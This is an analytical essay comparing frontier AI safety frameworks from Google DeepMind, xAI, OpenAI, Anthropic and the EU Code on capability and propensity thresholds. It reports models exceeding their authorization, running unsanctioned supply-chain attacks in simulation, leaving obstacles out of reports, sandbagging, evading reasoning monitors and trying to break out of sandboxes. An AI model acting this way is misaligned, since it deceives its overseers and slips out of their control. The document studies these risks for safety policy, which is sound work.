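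A model reaches the first level in Google DeepMind's framework if, without further safeguards, the company can't rule out that the model's situational awareness and stealth could let it significantly undermine human control. Situational awareness here means being able to work out and use relevant facts about where it is running, and stealth means being able to get around basic oversight. The company suggests automatically monitoring the model's written reasoning as a first safeguard. At the second level, this monitoring is no longer enough to rule out the danger.

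Google DeepMind's instrumental reasoning levels concern only ability, although their name brings to mind instrumental convergence. A model could be able to reason instrumentally without tending to act on its conclusions. For example, it could explain why an agent with almost any goal would avoid being switched off, and still let people switch it off. This trigger is therefore closer to Carlsmith's strategic awareness than to goal-directedness.

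Testing capabilities first is sensible if nobody can measure a model's goals, because a model without stealth or situational awareness would struggle to undermine its overseers whatever its goals. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues built five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness for *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). They argued that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm through scheming, and found no concerning levels of either ability in the 2025 models they tested.

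These evaluations measure a model's ability to recognise tests and hide information, and it would need the same abilities to cheat on them. A model without these abilities can't fake a low score, but one that has both might sandbag, or deliberately underperform. A low score is therefore most reliable for models that are clearly weak. As models get close to the threshold, testers need other evidence, such as the scores of earlier versions.

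### xAI's limit on dishonesty

Unlike the other three companies, xAI has set a numerical limit on a propensity related to loss of control. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 requires that, before release, a model be dishonest less than half the time on the MASK benchmark. Testers first ask the model neutral questions to find out what it believes. Then they pressure it to state the opposite, for instance by asking it to act as the press officer of a company with something to hide. MASK counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model believes, so it measures honesty separately from factual accuracy.

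The limit is lenient, since a model that lied in 490 out of 1,000 cases would pass. xAI also requires that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. That test also measures a propensity, in the sense that it counts how often the model answers when it could, but it concerns misuse.

An outsider can check much more easily whether xAI has kept to a numerical limit than whether a company has met a promise to require "stronger evidence". But the dishonesty rate is weak evidence of whether a model would try to escape human control. A model that lies while playing a press officer may be faithfully doing the job it was given, and a model with a hidden goal would have good reason to tell the truth on MASK. Lowering the limit from one half to one tenth would not solve either problem, though it would usefully make models more honest under pressure.

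### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission published the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in July 2025. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models. An appendix to that chapter lists capabilities, propensities and affordances separately as sources of systemic risk, meaning risk large enough to affect the whole EU market or society.

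The listed capabilities include hacking, long-term planning and evading human oversight. The propensities include misalignment with human intent, lawlessness, collusion with other AI systems, and "goal-pursuing", resistance to goal modification or "power-seeking". The third group includes access to tools, the degree of human oversight and the number of users. An assistant that edits hospital prescriptions would raise a question in each group: whether it can calculate a dose, how often it ignores a doctor's instruction, and whether anyone checks the result before a patient takes the drug.

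This list treats propensity and capability equally, but the Code's rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable do not. Companies must define risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and may add propensities, risk estimates or other measures. A company could therefore run many propensity tests and still base every tier on capability. The Code requires the tiers to be measurable but doesn't set a numerical limit on any propensity.

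| Framework | What triggers safeguards | Where propensity enters | Numerical limit on a propensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Weapons help, capacity for sabotage in high-stakes settings, automated research | Risk Reports, and arguments that capable systems are safe | None |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | High or Critical capability in three areas | Safeguards against misalignment; more evidence during training since August 2026 | None |
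| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Critical Capability Levels, including instrumental reasoning | Mostly through monitoring once a model is capable enough | None |
| xAI (August 2025) | Results on benchmarks for misuse and loss of control | Directly, as a condition of release | Dishonest less than 1 time in 2; answers to restricted weapons questions less than 1 in 20 |
| EU Code (July 2025) | Risk tiers that each company defines by capability | A listed source of risk, and an optional part of the tiers | None |

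### Two decisions about Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI released a version of Astra that had crossed the company's highest capability threshold for hacking, and held back the next version because of how it behaved.

OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and began releasing it two days later. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities, and that the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Reaching the threshold restricted how people could use the model but didn't prevent its release.

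OpenAI had propensity results for GPT-6 Astra as well. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers alignment and capability separately. The alignment tests checked whether the model obeyed restrictions, misled users about its code, and left a trap alone when stuck on a hard hacking problem. OpenAI also used records of its employees' coding work to forecast misbehaviour.

GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October, but OpenAI held it back in late September. The company's reason, reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), was that the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. These are propensities, though they also depend partly on ability, since a model can exceed its authority because it has misunderstood the limits.

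The different outcomes make sense if the two problems need different safeguards. OpenAI can reduce the danger of hacking skills by refusing a recognisable category of requests. But a model's tendency to exceed its authority can show up in any task, so a filter that blocks requests for attack code won't stop an agent from using somebody else's password to finish a spreadsheet.

But the contrast doesn't show that OpenAI applies a stricter standard to propensity. In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra had completed unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of runs, and OpenAI released that model. Holding back GPT-6.1 may also have been easier because customers could keep using GPT-6. OpenAI hasn't said what rate of overstepping would have been low enough for release, so outsiders can't tell how close the decision was.

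The release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November makes the standard even harder to work out. thezvi quotes OpenAI as reporting that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section titled "Blocker Deception". Poor communication about completed work was one of the reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may still have been much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect, but the quoted comparison is with GPT-6.

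thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models become more capable. That is a reasonable worry, but recognising a test can also make a model's measured behaviour worse, so the direction of the error isn't certain.

### The case for putting capability first

The frameworks put capability first partly because of misuse, where a model's propensities offer protection only by leading it to refuse. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that a few sentences of instructions can shift a model's propensities, but such instructions can't give it knowledge it lacks.

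A developer that relies on a low attempt rate has no protection left if the model's weights are stolen. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has a copy can run it without the developer's filters and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The thief still gets the model's capability, which is why Anthropic includes theft in its recommendations for both weapons thresholds.

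The third reason is that good behaviour is easier to fake than ability. A model that lacks the skill to find a security flaw can't find one by pretending. Cheating and sandbagging can also distort capability scores, but testers have better ways to expose hidden ability than to prove that good behaviour is sincere.

Putting capability first means planning for the worst the model could do, whoever controls it. The resulting safeguards also affect people with good intentions. A hospital's security team may need the same hacking skills as a criminal, and OpenAI's restrictions on Astra have to keep those skills from most of the public. Such restrictions are easiest to justify when an attack could cause enormous damage and few people need the ability for ordinary work.

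None of these arguments shows that propensity evidence is useless. The first two are about people misusing a model, so they carry little weight for an agent that a developer runs internally, where there is no criminal to give it a goal or thief to remove its safety training. The third does apply to loss of control, but it is a reason to improve propensity tests and not rely on them alone.

### When every new model is over the threshold

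A threshold is useful for comparing models only while some are above it and others below. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol at Critical in cybersecurity, the top of its scale, so the classification can't distinguish between them. If future models are all at Critical too, OpenAI will learn nothing unexpected from classifying a new one at that level.

When models already succeed in most attempts, differences in capability also have less effect on estimates of expected harm, because success rates have little room left to rise. Suppose two models each get a million opportunities to cause harm. The first makes an attempt in one of every thousand and succeeds 90% of the time, while the second makes an attempt in one of every million and always succeeds. The first will succeed about 900 times and the second about once, and almost all of that difference comes from the attempt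 rate.

Capability still matters above the threshold. A scale that stops at Critical would give the same label to a model that could attack a small company and one that could attack an entire power grid. Developers could add higher levels, but they would need tests hard enough to tell those levels apart, and many tests have become too easy for recent models soon after the tests appeared. Models at the same level in one area can also differ in another. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were both Critical for hacking, but only Astra reached High for AI self-improvement.

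Uncertainty near a threshold causes a similar problem. METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk was low but disagreed about how confident anyone could be that the models hadn't crossed a threshold. Resolving that disagreement would have helped to decide which procedures applied, but it wouldn't have changed the evidence about the risk itself. That risk depends on what the models can do, what they actually do, and what stops them from doing harm.

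Developers could use a capability test to avoid studying propensity while models were weak. Once models are strong, the same test shows that developers have to study propensity, but it gives little help with how to do so.

### Inability, control and trustworthiness

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The idea comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish several arguments that an AI developer could make. Three of them are closely related to the two kinds of evaluation:

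- **Inability:** the system couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- **Control:** the system might be able to, but the measures around it would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause a catastrophe, but it won't.

An inability argument needs only capability evaluations, provided that they bring out what the model can do. The argument works whatever goals the model has, so a developer that can make it doesn't need to solve the problems with measuring propensity. Hubinger's scheme and Google DeepMind's instrumental reasoning levels both use this argument first.

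A trustworthiness argument depends on propensity evidence, and the standard is much harder to meet because a clean test result doesn't rule out behaviour that is rare or that a model avoids when it recognises a test. Anthropic also worries that very capable systems may do much of the research behind the safety case, so the argument it recommends has to account for the possibility that those systems might have manipulated the evidence.

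Control uses both kinds of evidence. Testers can instruct a capable model to get past the safeguards, which tests its capability against its monitors. If the model fails even when it tries, the developer can tolerate more uncertainty about whether it would try. But a control argument weakens as models improve. thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitors of its written reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra does in some tests, though monitors that saw both its reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage.

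OpenAI now combines these arguments differently at each stage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. During training, OpenAI relies heavily on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet fully rely on alignment. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated environment. As a model gains wider access, the argument for its safety has to depend more on its alignment.

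This order is sensible because an isolated model has fewer affordances, so a mistake about its propensities does less damage, and the developer can collect evidence before needing to rely on it. However, the evidence comes from different conditions than those in which it will matter. A model's behavior without internet access reveals very little about what it will do with a connection. OpenAI tries to fill this gap by monitoring internal use, which at least involves real work, before a public release.

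For Anthropic's third threshold, the argument similarly moves from inability to a mixture of control and trustworthiness. The fourth threshold requires more of a developer whose systems can automate AI research. The developer should argue that nobody has deliberately or inadvertently trained the systems to have dangerous goals, or that they are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. The first option is a claim about the content of the systems' goals, which a low rate of bad behaviour can't establish, as the example of the office assistant that promotes cloud computing showed.

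### Does any framework measure goal-directedness?

None of these frameworks uses a formal measure of goal-directedness such as MEG or Everitt and colleagues' capability-conditioned score, though several refer to goal-directedness or something close to it. Anthropic requires a "moderate capacity" for goal-directed operation before its misalignment threshold applies, but gives no scale for telling moderate from low. It also treats goal-directedness as a capacity and asks what a system could do "if directed toward" sabotage, which leaves open whether anything directs the system toward it.

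The EU Code instead classifies goal-pursuing as a propensity. Both classifications have some merit, because keeping to a plan for a week requires both the skill to do it and the inclination to do it. But a company could satisfy Anthropic's wording by testing a model on long tasks, and the Code's by counting the actions it takes without being asked. Neither result would show how much of the model's behaviour a goal explains.

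Google DeepMind tests for a precondition of one dangerous kind of goal-directed behaviour, and xAI measures how often its models lie. OpenAI tests whether models obey restrictions that conflict with their task, which more directly addresses the concern that a model might pursue its task too single-mindedly. Varying how much the restriction hinders the task would help to distinguish a goal from a habit.

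Even a good measure of goal-directedness would be hard to turn into a threshold. Customers want an agent that keeps working on a long job and gets around ordinary obstacles, and such an agent would score highly for goal-directedness towards its assigned task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would also have scored highly. A cap on the score would rule out useful agents along with dangerous ones, so a developer would have to limit how far a model goes when its task conflicts with its instructions, and measure that separately.
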